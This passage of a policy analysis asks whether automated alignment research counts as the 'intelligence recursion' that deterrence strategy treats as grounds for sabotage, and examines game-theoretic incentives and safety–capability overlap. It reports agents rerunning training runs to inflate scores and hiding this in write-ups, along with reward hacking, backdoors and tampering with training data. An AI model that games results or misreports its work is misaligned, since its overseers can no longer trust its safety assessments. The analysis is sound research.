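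Such tests take time, and Carlsmith thinks lack of time is one of the most serious ways the plan could fail. A developer could build an excellent automated alignment researcher but not run it for long enough before the next, more capable system arrived. He therefore wants developers to limit the pace of capability research even if automation succeeds, and he considers a frantic burst of automated alignment work during an intelligence explosion extremely dangerous.

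## Whether automated alignment research crosses the line

A developer could set out only to make its next model safe and still end up doing what MAIM treats as grounds for sabotage. The argument has four steps:

1. The red line is fully autonomous AI research and development.
2. The developers' alignment plans aim to hand most research decisions to AI systems.
3. Aligning a successor is part of building it.
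4. So the plans, if developers carry them through, are an intelligence recursion or an inseparable part of one.

The conclusion doesn't quite follow. AI systems could make nearly all the decisions in alignment research while people still designed the networks, chose the data and ran the pre-training, which would leave AI development as a whole far from autonomous. The argument also needs the premise that developers will automate the rest of the work. Some clearly intend to, since OpenAI wants a single system to do both kinds of research. But a developer that automated only its alignment work could reasonably reject the argument.

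### How much autonomy is full autonomy

Autonomy comes in degrees, so "fully autonomous" is an awkward place to draw a line. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has divided the research work of a frontier AI company into more than sixty tasks and rated each from 0 to 5 for how far current systems automate it. Read literally, the definition of a recursion requires the top rating on every task, so a laboratory could stay within the rules by leaving one trivial task to a human. No rival would accept that, so the line has to mean something like "nearly autonomous, in the ways that matter", which is vaguer but still has clear cases at both ends.

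It also matters whether the people involved are needed. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) describes recursive self-improvement as full automation that needs no human intervention. A laboratory's systems could reach the point of not needing intervention while its staff still intervened every day out of caution. The laboratory would not yet be running a fully autonomous project, but it could start one at any time, and a worried rival would probably care more about that ability.

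*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers from frontier companies, universities and elsewhere. Seventeen of them expected a gradual path, which the paper divides into three stages. AI tools first speed up people's work, then agents take over whole sub-tasks while people still set the overall direction, and finally agents run complete research cycles alone. One professor expected companies to push towards full automation because by then "the human will become the bottleneck".

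Developers might resist that pressure and keep the right to approve each new model. This would help against loss of control, provided that the people approving a model understood it, but it would do much less to prevent a strategic monopoly. Suppose a human team needs twelve months to produce a new generation of model, eleven for the research and one for a final review. If AI systems did the research a hundred times faster and people kept the month of review, the cycle would take about five weeks, ignoring the time spent waiting for experiments. Development would run about eleven times faster. Even with people reviewing every generation, that is more than the tenfold speedup that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang used to show why a recursion would be alarming.

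*Superintelligence Strategy* uses the word "recursion" even for a project under human supervision. Its definition includes the words "fully autonomous", but the paper ends by looking forward to a "slow, multilaterally supervised intelligence recursion" at some later time, when relations between the great powers have improved. Hendrycks and colleagues would accept that project because it would move slowly, tolerate little risk, and give other states a part in its supervision and a share of its benefits. A single company that kept its own staff in charge of approvals would offer rivals none of these assurances.

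### Who makes the decisions

The plans aim to hand over most research decisions to AI systems, at least in their later stages. By the end of the scheme that Bowkis and colleagues describe, people act as a funding body. A funding body has real power because it can refuse to pay for research, but it doesn't do the research itself.

Agents make consequential choices well before that stage. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of automated red teaming, in which an agent tries to provoke a model into misbehaving. People may have set the goal, but the agent decides which behaviours to look for, how to build the test situation, how to interpret what the model did and how to present the result. These choices look like technical details, but together they affect whether the experiment is valid and whether its errors are likely to recur in other experiments. The people who assemble the safety assessment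 then have to judge both.

Counting decisions doesn't show how much control people have kept, because some decisions matter far more than others. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, Anthropic reported in June 2026 that people were responsible for only a single-digit percentage of directional decisions. The choice of which model to train next counts as one decision, and so does a choice between two similar experiments. People who make five decisions in a hundred could therefore determine most of what the laboratory does, or very little of it. Anthropic did not regard the figure as evidence of a recursion, and stressed that full recursive self-improvement had not yet happened.

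The claim that developers plan to hand over most decisions is therefore sound for the ambitious versions of their plans, but weaker for OpenAI's more modest description of its 2028 goal.

### Whether aligning a model is part of building it

Most alignment work happens in post-training, so an AI system that chooses training data to make a new model honest has helped build that model. *When AI Builds AI* (2026), an expert workshop report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), uses a similarly broad notion of building when it describes each generation of AI systems as contributing to the next.

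However, much alignment research doesn't involve working on a successor. Researchers can study a model that already exists, or a small one that nobody will release. Hendrycks and colleagues list three kinds of safeguard for a recursion, and only one, model-level control, changes the model. Boxing limits what the model can reach, such as by cutting its connections to the outside world. Monitoring uses lie detectors that probe the model's internal activity, or other AI systems that scan its code for back doors. An agent that invents a better lie detector doesn't make the next model more capable.

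This is a good objection, but it doesn't cover the checks that decide whether a new model may go into service. In Bowkis and colleagues' scheme, Agent N+1 joins the research workforce only after passing a safety assessment, so the assessment is a step in the production cycle even if it doesn't change the model. In the twelve-month example, the month of human review limited the speedup to about elevenfold. If AI systems also do the review a hundred times faster, the whole cycle takes less than four days and the speedup rises to a hundredfold. Reliable automated checking, the part of the plan most directly aimed at safety, would thus remove the last constraint that kept development near human speed.

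Aligning or certifying a successor is therefore part of building it, while studying existing models is not. "Automated alignment research" includes both kinds of work, so whether it crosses the line depends on the project and on how a rival interprets the line.

### Five cases and three readings

The red line can be read in at least three ways, based on autonomy, activity or effect. If it is about autonomy, a project crosses it when AI systems do research on any subject without human direction. If it is about activity, a project crosses it when AI systems do the work of producing the next model. If it is about effect, a project crosses it when the automated work makes AI much more capable, or makes that happen much sooner. The table applies these readings to five kinds of project, from the least to the most worrying.

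| Project | By autonomy | By activity | By effect on capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI writes code for a human alignment team | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted unless the speedup is large |
| Agents optimise an alignment benchmark on a small, fixed model | Borderline | Permitted | Permitted unless the methods help larger models become more capable |
| Agents with read-only access study a model's internals | Crosses if nobody directs them | Permitted | Depends on who uses the findings |
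| Agents run post-training on a production model | Depends on who sets the goals | Crosses | Probably crosses |
| Agent N designs and certifies Agent N+1 while people sign | Crosses, unless the signature involves real review | Crosses | Crosses |

AI-written code could cross the line if states judge it by how much AI speeds up progress, even though the definition of a recursion expressly excludes AI-assisted research. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises an assessment of research at Anthropic that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published in November 2026. METR estimated that capabilities were advancing roughly twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of about 1.3 to 3 times, and that most of the acceleration probably came from AI doing AI research. Anthropic may therefore already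 have crossed a line set at a doubling of the pace, with people still in charge, though it is well short of one set at ten times.

The benchmark case covers Anthropic's two experiments of 2026, in which agents chose the methods but people set the problem and the scoring. The table lists the case as borderline because the agents were autonomous only in how they pursued the goal.

Agents with read-only access can inspect a model's weights and internal activity but can't change them. In this case, reading the red line by autonomy conflicts most sharply with reading it by activity. A thousand agents could do such work for a year with nobody directing them and produce no new model. A rival that treated this as recursion would be punishing autonomy for its own sake. But someone else could use the agents' findings to train a better model, and read-only access doesn't prevent that.

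Something close to the post-training case has already happened. In July 2026 OpenAI announced that its model GPT-5.6 Sol had helped post-train a smaller model, Luna, saving its researchers several weeks. According to The Decoder, Sol did this autonomously from a fairly underspecified prompt. Sol was not producing a stronger successor to itself, but agents that can post-train a small model may soon be able to post-train a large one. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* that Luna's system card, the 81-page document in which OpenAI describes the model and its tests, did not mention Sol's part in the work. A rival relying on the system card would not have known that Sol was involved.

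The value of human sign-off on Agent N+1 depends on whether the reviewers could have found a reason to refuse. A reviewer exercises control if she has run some of her own tests and has time to investigate an odd result, but not if she has only a summary written by Agent N and little time before the deadline.

The strategy paper's definition depends on both how autonomously an AI system works and what it does. Under this test, coding help, benchmark work on small models and read-only study do not cross the line. Agent N designing Agent N+1 crosses it if human sign-off is a formality. Post-training crosses it only when agents also decide what the model should become, and even then someone defending the work could argue that people did the pre-training. This test seems the fairest option because it permits much useful safety work that poses little threat.

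### Where current practice falls

According to the AI Security Institute, as of the end of November 2026, agents write and run code, repair research infrastructure and carry out experiments, and in some projects they propose and test their own ideas. People still set priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. Three tests from the second half of 2026 help show how much of this division of labour is a choice and how much is due to what the systems can't yet do.

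*TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026), the study most favourable to the agents, measured how well models choose and interpret experiments. The benchmark has eight open-ended problems typical of frontier AI research. The model under test designs each experiment, a separate coding agent carries it out, and the model decides what to try next. The coding agent is the same for every model. Each run ends after 40 hours of chip time or 120 hours of elapsed time. Twenty-four human experts attempted the same problems, with at least two on each, and the best expert attempt on each problem set the standard.

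The score is a compute multiplier, so a researcher who matches the expert's result with half the experimental compute scores 2. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3, which means it would need about 17 hours of chip time where the best expert needed 40. It also cost about a thirtieth as much per run as the experts did on average. The uncertainty range is wide (1.15 to 4.37), but even the low end is above the best human attempts.

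This affects how fast a recursion could go, because waiting for experiments limits the speedup. Sherburn finds that the multiplier of the best models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. The models' final scores show no such acceleration, and their doubling time is still about 14.6 months. The models seem to need much less compute to reach good results, while the quality of their final results improves at the old pace.

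TasteVal gives the model its problem. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, tested for Epoch AI whether agents could invent a new post-training technique. They gave 3,000 hours of chip time each to GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, and compared the results with a recent human invention, unknown to both models, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Sol's technique, which apparently copied older methods, achieved 15% of the human technique's gain once Owen and Bye adjusted for its slower training. Fable 5's technique brought no improvement. Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, had probably seen the human paper in training but still fell short of its result, so carrying out a known idea was also difficult for the models.

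Both write-ups were misleading. The agents had repeated nearly identical training runs until one scored higher by chance, and their reasoning showed that they knew this would inflate the scores. Sol's write-up left the reruns out, and Fable 5's mentioned them only in passing. For a plan in which Agent N certifies Agent N+1, the misreporting matters more than the low scores. A developer could wait for more inventive agents, but it still couldn't rely on their safety assessments if they presented chance results as discoveries.

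Kirgis and colleagues tested agents on work closer to ordinary research, in what they call shadow evaluations. They took the central questions of two unpublished conference papers and gave each to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 of model use and further credits for chips. The original authors, who had spent months on the same questions, then graded the results as conference reviewers would. The agents did all the engineering without help, but their papers scored 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

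The reasons are mostly failures of judgement. The agents proposed directions much like the authors' own, then abandoned them based on small or artificial datasets. They gave up their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours and never fundamentally changed course. AI reviewers they consulted found many of the faults that the human graders later raised, but the agents added caveats instead of redesigning the study. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. A second attempt at one of the questions, with GPT-5.6 Sol, went wrong in nearly all the same ways. Two papers make a small sample, the graders knew that an AI system had written them, and developers have since released stronger models, so the result is better evidence of which skills lag than of how long they will lag.

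Anthropic found a similar weakness when it tested Fable 5 on safety research. Its benchmark consists of 92 pairs of proposals for safety experiments, and experienced researchers had judged which proposal in each pair was better. Fable 5 chose the one they preferred 60% of the time. Random guessing would match their choice 50% of the time, and Anthropic estimates that another human researcher would match it 77% of the time.

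The results are fairly consistent. Given a fixed problem and a score, the best agents now match or beat experts. They are much worse at choosing the problem, recognising an inadequate result and starting again, and people still make these decisions. Current practice thus routinely includes the coding and benchmark cases, and at least part of the post-training case. Anthropic's trial in which Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early Opus 4.8 is also close to the post-training case, although people set the target. None of this meets the combined test of autonomy and activity.

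That could change quickly. According to Mowshowitz, METR saw no bottleneck at Anthropic that would stop the acceleration, and he thinks a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. The failures in open-ended research cast doubt on that extrapolation, but they are a poor reason to postpone deciding where the line is.

### Why a more precise line may fit worse

One remedy for this uncertainty would be to define the line more exactly. The researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed in August and September 2025 disagreed about whether that would work. Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, but even those who favoured red lines saw problems in applying them.

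A forecasting researcher at a non-profit organisation described the main difficulty: "The more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the risk of an intelligence explosion. TasteVal provides an example from after the interviews. If two governments had agreed in 2025 to treat it as an emergency when an AI system beat human experts at running AI experiments, Opus 5.5 would have met that concrete threshold in October 2026, when people were still choosing the research questions. A rule against post-training without a human signature could instead miss the danger. It would allow Agent N's design for Agent N+1 as long as somebody had signed, while catching an agent that made minor improvements to a small customer-service model overnight.

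Others worried about timing. One researcher at a frontier company thought that automating AI research might turn out to be "not that big of a deal", in which case a ban would have blocked useful progress for nothing. Another, who had left such a company, also saw the opposite danger, that a line drawn too late would be useless when people needed it. A third called red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". This is perhaps the best argument for them, since a crude rule is hard for a clever developer to argue with.

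Five of the interviewees clearly preferred transparency, such as mandatory reports on how far a company has automated its research and more outside knowledge of the models it uses internally. Transparency suits a gradual process because a government can watch a trend without deciding in advance which point is intolerable. It is less suited to deterrence, which requires a state to know roughly what will provoke an attack, so reports could inform a deterrent threat but couldn't replace it.

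The interviews are better evidence of what the arguments are than of how common each view is. Field and his co-authors invited 182 researchers, not chosen at random, and found ten of the 25 they interviewed through personal contacts and recommendations. The interviews also predate all the 2026 results. The point about concreteness doesn't depend on the sample, though, and the table of cases supports it. Activity is the easiest of the three readings to write into a rule, while effect on capability is closest to what rivals fear and the hardest to establish before it happens.

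### Automated safeguards research within the strategy

The proposal behind the red line also depends on research that might cross it. Hendrycks and colleagues consider a recursion ill-advised at present, but they describe how a project could make one less dangerous. A population of AI researchers would change rapidly, so its safeguards would have to keep up. Thorough human review would remain available as a last resort, but it would slow the AIs to human speed. They conclude that AIs "will need to research how to improve these safeguards".

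So the people who proposed the red line accept something close to the argument's conclusion. They regard automated alignment research as a working part of a recursion, and think a recursion without it would be worse. They can still consistently hold that states should deter a recursion now and that AI systems should do this research later, in a slow project that several states supervise.

Hendrycks and his co-authors also write that controlling a recursion requires controlling its first step, and that safeguards for today's systems are only moderately dependable. The safeguards must therefore improve before even the supervised version of that project can safely begin. The strategy does not say whether AI systems may do most of the work of improving them. If they may, the strategy needs to specify which automated research is acceptable in the meantime. If only people may do it, Pachocki's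 doubts about unaided human research suggest a very long wait.

For intelligence recursion, its appendix proposes tracking the "fraction of compute spent on safeguards upgrades" and how much risk of human extinction a project will tolerate. The compute measure makes some sense, because chips that are testing safeguards aren't speeding up development. But it measures a project's priorities, and the red line concerns autonomy. A project with no human involvement that spent 40% of its compute on safeguards would score four times as high as a cautious human team that spent 10%. The share can also rise while the danger grows. If a project multiplies its total compute by ten and raises the safeguards share from 10% to 40%, the compute left for everything else still grows more than sixfold.

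## Why better alignment may not reassure a rival

Even if states agreed on which projects count as alignment research, and the research succeeded, a rival might still want to stop the developer from doing it. Hendrycks and colleagues see two dangers in a recursion, loss of control and strategic monopoly. Alignment research directly lowers only the first, and it may make the second more likely by giving the developer a system that reliably does what it is told.

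Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) make a similar point in *Against racing to AGI*, which lists five ways advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. Solving alignment removes only one of them, takeover by a misaligned system. The other four are misuse of an aligned system, preventive war, a build-up of disruptions that ends in collapse, and a gradual transfer of power to systems that each behave as intended.

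### A worked example

A simple formula shows how the two fears combine. Let p be the chance that the developer loses control of its system, and L the cost of that to the rival. If the developer keeps control, let d be the chance that it uses the system to dominate the rival, and D the cost of being dominated. Then:

Rival's expected loss = pL + (1 − p)dD

In a purely illustrative case, L is 100, D is 80 and d is 0.5. If p is 0.30, the rival expects to lose 30 from loss of control and 28 from domination, or 58 in all. If excellent alignment research cuts p to 0.05, the expected loss from loss of control falls to 5, but the expected loss from domination rises to 38, because the project is more likely to stay under its owner's control. The total is then 43. The developer has cut the risk of losing control by five sixths, but the rival's expected loss has fallen by only about a quarter. Even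 perfect alignment would leave the rival's expected loss at 40.

Whether better alignment prevents an attack depends on how much harm the rival expects sabotage to bring on itself, including the risk of retaliation. If the rival puts that harm at 50 and expects sabotage to remove both dangers, better alignment prevents the attack. If it puts the harm at 35, it attacks either way.

The table repeats the calculation for rivals with other beliefs.

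| What the rival believes | d | D | Loss if p = 0.30 | Loss if p = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 0.5 | 80 | 58 | 43 |
| Domination would do limited harm | 0.5 | 30 | 40.5 | 19.3 |
| The owner is unlikely to seek domination | 0.1 | 80 | 35.6 | 12.6 |
| Domination is likely, and worse than loss of control | 0.9 | 120 | 105.6 | 107.6 |

In the last row, better alignment makes the rival worse off, which happens whenever dD is greater than L. Since d can't exceed 1, the rival must regard domination as worse than loss of control, which is a strange view if loss of control means that everyone dies. A government might still hold this view if it regarded a runaway AI system as a speculative accident that somebody would probably contain, and its own overthrow as the worst possible outcome. But most cases seem closer to the first row, where alignment helps, though much less than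 its developers might expect.

The formula also treats d as fixed, but better alignment may raise it. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) argues that many current alignment techniques probably increase the risk of catastrophic misuse. An owner can't carry out a long plan of conquest with a system that keeps pursuing its own goals. If better alignment cut p to 0.05 but raised d from 0.5 to 0.7, the whole benefit would disappear and the rival's loss would again be about 58.

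### The developer's incentives

Better alignment may also make the developer more eager to go ahead. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, model two countries that each choose between a normal and an accelerated programme. If either accelerates, both bear a shared loss from the added risk. They find that mutual restraint is stable only if this loss exceeds what a country expects to gain by accelerating alone. If the gain is 20 and the shared loss is 30, neither country wants to break mutual restraint. If alignment research then cuts the shared loss to 10, both want to accelerate. Abraham and colleagues don't draw this conclusion. Their shared loss also includes misuse and war between great powers, so alignment would remove only part of it.

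*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models two countries that can sabotage each other. In the simplest version of the game, both do so even though cooperation would bring more growth. Adding shared dangers such as misalignment could create conditions for cooperation. If fear of a shared accident helps restrain the two countries, better alignment may weaken that restraint by reducing the fear.

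A large shared danger may not restrain anyone once a race is under way, according to Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*. If a misaligned system would ruin the winner and the loser alike, a country gains no protection by coming second. The cost of ruin appears on both sides of its calculation and cancels out. What remains is the smallest prize for which a country would deploy first:

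Smallest prize = I ÷ [(1 − 2S)π]

Here I is the cost of deployment, S is the share of the prize that the loser gets, and π is the chance that the system is aligned. If I is 10 and S is 0, raising π from 0.5 to 0.9 lowers the threshold from 20 to about 11. Better alignment leads a country to deploy for a smaller prize because the country is more likely to collect it.

The incentive is even stronger for a developer that thinks its own safety work is better than its rival's. Tan calls this extra motive a saviour premium, and calculates it as the cost of ruin multiplied by the difference between the two sides' chances of success. If the cost of ruin is 100, and a developer gives itself a 90% chance of building an aligned system and its rival 60%, the premium is 30. With a deployment cost of 10, the developer would go first even if the prize were worth nothing. The rival may well not share the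 developer's opinion, and would see only a competitor rushing to deploy.

A developer should therefore not expect its safety record to protect it from attack. This is not a good reason to do less alignment research, since loss of control would be a disaster for everybody.

### Lowering the fear of domination

A rival that mainly fears loss of control is the easiest to reassure. The article that *Qiushi* published before the Shenzhen meeting warned of this danger, so at least some people in the Chinese system take it seriously. According to Mazarr, most reports on official thinking in China indicate that its experts see the competition as gradual and don't expect a sudden, profound disadvantage. Beijing may therefore consider domination fairly unlikely for now.

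There are also substantive reasons to put it low. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon shares Delaney's doubt that AI could disarm a nuclear power. He also does not expect it to provide a perfect defence against nuclear attack. The attacker could never rehearse a disarming strike under real conditions, and the defender could use decoys and move its weapons unpredictably. If the rival accepts this argument, its position looks more like the second row of the table, where better alignment cuts the expected loss by more than half. But Karl Mueller warns in the same collection that a government that wrongly expected a disarming strike could still attack to prevent it.

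Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest that rivals develop safety techniques together and agree on minimum standards for what AI systems should be aligned to. Shared techniques would make accidents less likely on both sides, but an owner could still turn a well-aligned system against its rival. The agreement on standards matters more here, because d depends on whose interests the system serves. Aligning a system to one group gives no protection to people outside it. Aligning it to everyone would protect them, but it is hard to imagine a government paying for a system that gave a rival's citizens the same weight as its own.

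The owner could also promise not to seek domination. Delaney doubts that such a promise would hold, because a state that dominated the others would no longer have to worry about international pressure. He suggests that the United States could instead write the promise into its model specifications, the documents that set out how a model should behave. American AI systems would have to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments, and would have to block any attempt to build a system without this rule.

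This would lower d directly. In the illustrative figures, cutting d from 0.5 to 0.1 without improving alignment lowers the rival's loss from 58 to about 36, while improving alignment alone lowers it to 43. Doing both lowers it to about 13. The two also depend on each other, since a rule in a specification binds a model only if training makes the model follow it. Good alignment methods would therefore make the promise credible.

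If a system blocks its owners from replacing it, they can't fully correct it, which is close to the definition of loss of control. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung describe a choice between two kinds of alignment. A dynamically aligned system follows its owner's wishes as they change, so it will help with a war of conquest if the owner comes to want one. A statically aligned system keeps the goals it started with, which limits misuse but may leave it misaligned once the owner's goals change. A milder rule, under which the system refuses to help with conquest but accepts retraining, keeps the system correctable but lets a future government train the refusal away. Delaney expects the United States to be reluctant to restrict itself even if the technical problems can be solved.

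Tan proposes sharing the prize. In his formula, giving the loser 40% raises the smallest prize worth deploying for from about 11 to about 56, with π still at 0.9. Sharing should also calm the rival, since a state that will receive a large share of the benefits has less to fear from coming second. But the winner would have to keep its word after winning, so the same doubt about promises applies.

### A Chinese reading of Anthropic's safety claims

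On 4 June 2026, Anthropic called for the option of a coordinated, verifiable slowdown or pause in frontier development. Less than two weeks later, five researchers responded in Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026). They describe the technical case at some length and then ask whose interests it serves.

Chinese commentators are sceptical partly because of Anthropic's commercial interests. The company had filed confidentially for a stock market listing three days before the call, and the figures it used to show that the danger was close also showed investors how advanced its models were. Little of this scepticism is distinctively Chinese. The commentary relies heavily on Western critics, including OpenAI's Sam Altman, who had called Anthropic's approach "fear-based marketing", and the AI specialist Gary Marcus, who thought the evidence showed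 only faster programming under human oversight.

The political part is more relevant to the fear of domination. Anthropic had told the American military that Claude must not be used for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. The Fudan researchers argue that these limits mainly protect people in the United States and leave foreign military and intelligence work largely unrestricted. They cite a Financial Times report that Anthropic had sent six engineers to the National Security Agency to help it use the company's Mythos model and design offensive cyber operations. They conclude that a company-led pause could become a rhetorical tool in competition between states.

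The commentary's account of Anthropic's limits is somewhat ungenerous, since a ban on fully autonomous weapons would also protect the foreigners such weapons might target. When the company refused to drop the limits in early 2026, the Defense Department declared it a supply chain risk, and Anthropic said it stood to lose billions of dollars in revenue. An observer would normally take such an expensive commitment as a sign of sincerity, but the commentary gives Anthropic little credit for it and treats the dispute as part of the company's brand.

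The university commentary shows how a safety claim can fail to reassure even a reader who accepts that some of the risks are real. Better alignment results would not resolve the complaint about the National Security Agency, because an intelligence service also wants a model that reliably follows instructions. The commentary doesn't discuss sabotage, however, and one university commentary can't establish what the Chinese government thinks.

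### Effects of the threat on safety work

If alignment doesn't remove the threat of sabotage, developers will have to do alignment research under that threat. The effect on the research depends heavily on how far up the escalation ladder a rival goes. A strike that destroys a data centre stops the project for a while, but covert interference may leave it running.

Hendrycks and colleagues include covert tampering with training data and model weights among the possible attacks. They do not say that it would damage alignment, but there is some reason to expect that it would. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung cite research in which a very small amount of further training undid a model's safety training. A saboteur who corrupted the last stages of training could therefore impair a model's good behaviour while leaving its abilities mostly intact. In the worked example, an attack that raised p from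 0.05 to 0.15 without stopping the project would raise the saboteur's own expected loss from 43 to 49.

Delaney describes another form of attack. China might plant a backdoor, a hidden flaw that it could later trigger, in American models, or merely claim to have done so. The United States might then be unable to trust its models with sensitive military tasks, which would make domination less likely. The same doubt would extend to models doing alignment research. This would particularly damage a plan in which each generation of AI systems helps to certify the next, because the developer would have to wonder whether the certifier was compromised. Even a false claim, which would take almost no resources to make, could do much of this damage.

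The developer's response could also do harm. Mueller divides the ways of averting an attack into protecting the project, threatening retaliation and reassuring the attacker. Mazarr favours a good deal of protection, including hiding and dispersing AI infrastructure. But *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) points out that a regime built on threats of sabotage is stable only if each side can see enough of the other's work. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe how a state that knows its rival has begun hiding projects might wrongly conclude that a particular data centre is training the most advanced system yet, and fire missiles at it. Secrecy would also make it harder for a developer to publish its alignment results or let outsiders check them for mistakes.

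A threatened developer also has a reason to hurry, because Mazarr argues that a state that reached superintelligence before its rivals attacked could then prevent the attack. Hurrying would worsen the shortage of time that worries Carlsmith. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that at twice the pace, each generation of AI systems is available for safety work for only half as long. They also worry that states deterring one another would train their systems to prevail over a powerful adversary, which might encourage the systems to seek power. They admit that states would probably train AI to favour their own interests anyway, so the added risk is unclear.

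Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think that if the threat slows everyone down, the extra time is a real benefit, though probably a temporary one, because better algorithms and chips will eventually make huge, vulnerable data centres unnecessary. They can't say whether deterrence would raise or lower the risk from misaligned AI overall.

How much the extra time improves safety depends largely on what the rival allows developers to do with it. If the rival treats automated alignment research itself as a breach, developers would have to rely mostly on human researchers, whose scarcity was the main reason for automating the work. The threat would do more for safety if it delayed the next generation of systems but left developers free to study the existing one.

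## Whether safety research can be separated from capability research

A rival willing to leave safety research alone would need a way to tell it from capability research. It could classify work by the researcher's purpose, such as making models honest, or by the method, such as reading a network's internal activity rather than training it. It could also classify work by its effect on a model's behaviour and abilities, or by what anyone later does with the findings.

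Safety research is easy to separate from capability research when its purpose, method, result and later uses all concern safety. For example, someone who wants to catch lies builds a lie detector without changing the model, the detector catches lies, and nobody finds another use for it. Few of the techniques that developers rely on are that easy to classify.

### Human feedback and the researcher's purpose

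From 2017 to 2020, Paul Christiano worked on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains models with human ratings, to help with alignment. OpenAI later used the technique in ChatGPT, which UBS estimated had 100 million monthly users two months after its release. Christiano defends his decision to work on RLHF in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023).

People disagree about how much the alignment work sped up AI. In the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, one critic estimated that ChatGPT's effect was equivalent to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI, and credited most of its success to human feedback. Christiano replied that training on examples of good dialogue would have worked about as well, and that companies would have adopted human feedback before long anyway. He was willing to accept the $10 billion figure because the critic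 assumed total AI investment of $200 billion to $500 billion a year, but he estimated that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed AGI by only one to four weeks. The critic later pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which had apparently been trained on dialogues without human feedback, and which the critic thought behaved too badly to be a viable product. This is some evidence that human feedback mattered, but the account of how Microsoft trained the chatbot was an outsider's guess.

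Even on Christiano's low estimate, research done for safety had effects beyond safety. He himself rejects the idea that progress on human feedback is automatically progress on alignment. A rule based on purpose would still have exempted the work on human feedback. Such a rule would also be easy to abuse, since a laboratory could claim a safety purpose for any project.

### Alignment methods that raise performance

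Reward hacking occurs when a model raises its score without doing the task better. Alignment researchers worry that a capable system might exploit its instructions in the same way. Reward hacking also makes training less effective, so even a developer with no interest in alignment has reason to fix it.

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) shows how large the benefit can be. The team, mostly from the health company Sword Health, trained one model to reply as a counsellor and another to write short stories. The reward came from a separate model that predicted which answers people would prefer. The predicted preference rose throughout training, but the score on an independent benchmark rose and then fell. By the end, about 60% of the counselling replies began with "Okay", and almost every story contained the word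 "galactic", whatever the prompt.

Their repair uses another language model to read a sample of answers every five training steps, look for tricks that the reward seems to favour, and write penalties for them. A judge model then checks every answer:

Reward = preference score − 0.5 × number of penalties triggered

The penalties raised the best score on the creative writing benchmark from 58.9 to 62.1 and the average late in training from 56.0 to 60.8. They also let training run for longer before it stopped helping, which is what a capability researcher would want. *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Deng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for mathematics. Its method restricts each change in the weights to directions typical of honest training runs, which delays reward hacking and better preserves performance on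 the task.

Reward hacking was also one of the ten problems in Anthropic's August 2026 experiment. The agents' best fix lowered the model's score on a school mathematics test by ten points, according to Yueh-Han and colleagues. This doesn't conflict with Baldo and colleagues' result, because they corrected the reward in training meant to improve the model, while the agents taught a finished model to stop exploiting loopholes. But a rule that listed "preventing reward hacking" as a safety topic would permit both kinds of work.

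Weak-to-strong training is even harder to classify as safety or capability research, because its measure of success, the performance gap recovered, measures performance. Alignment researchers want the method for supervising superhuman systems, but a company could want it for any job whose results its staff can't judge well. The method adds nothing where correct labels are cheap, since the developer can train on them directly. At the frontier, such labels are often expensive or don't exist, and Wen and colleagues expect that a general solution would help agents take on problems whose outcomes nobody can grade.

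Classifying research by its method doesn't separate safety from capability either. One of the agents' solutions in that experiment, which recovered 93% of the gap, trains a probe on the strong model's internal activity to find a pattern that seems to track truth. It then gives more weight to the training labels that agree with the probe. Reading a model's activity with a probe would normally count as interpretability research, but here the probe's output also affects how much the model learns from each label.

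Classifying research by its later use would catch problems that the other criteria miss. A method that reliably makes a model avoid one subject works for any subject, and *Position: The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026) warns that such methods could be used for censorship. It still opposes halting alignment research, because badly aligned models already harm people and more autonomous ones could do much worse. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung want technical alignment papers to include a short assessment of whether the technique would help irresponsible people misuse AI. That seems worth doing, but it requires forecasting, and ChatGPT would have been hard to foresee in 2017. A rule based on later use would have to either wait until the harm was done or forbid nearly all research.

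### Measuring the overlap

The remaining option is to judge research by its results, for which there are measurements. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) tested whether safety benchmarks measure anything other than general ability. Hendrycks and Khoja, who defend the red line on recursion, co-wrote the paper.

The method has three steps. Ren and colleagues collected the scores of 26 chat models on a dozen capability benchmarks, covering mathematics, general knowledge, reasoning and the like. They then computed the first principal component, which is the weighted sum of the benchmarks on which the models differ most. It captured about 71% of the variation between models, and each model's value on it is its capability score. Finally, they ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated how well the two rankings agree. With no ties, the formula is:

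ρ = 1 − 6Σd² ÷ [n(n² − 1)]

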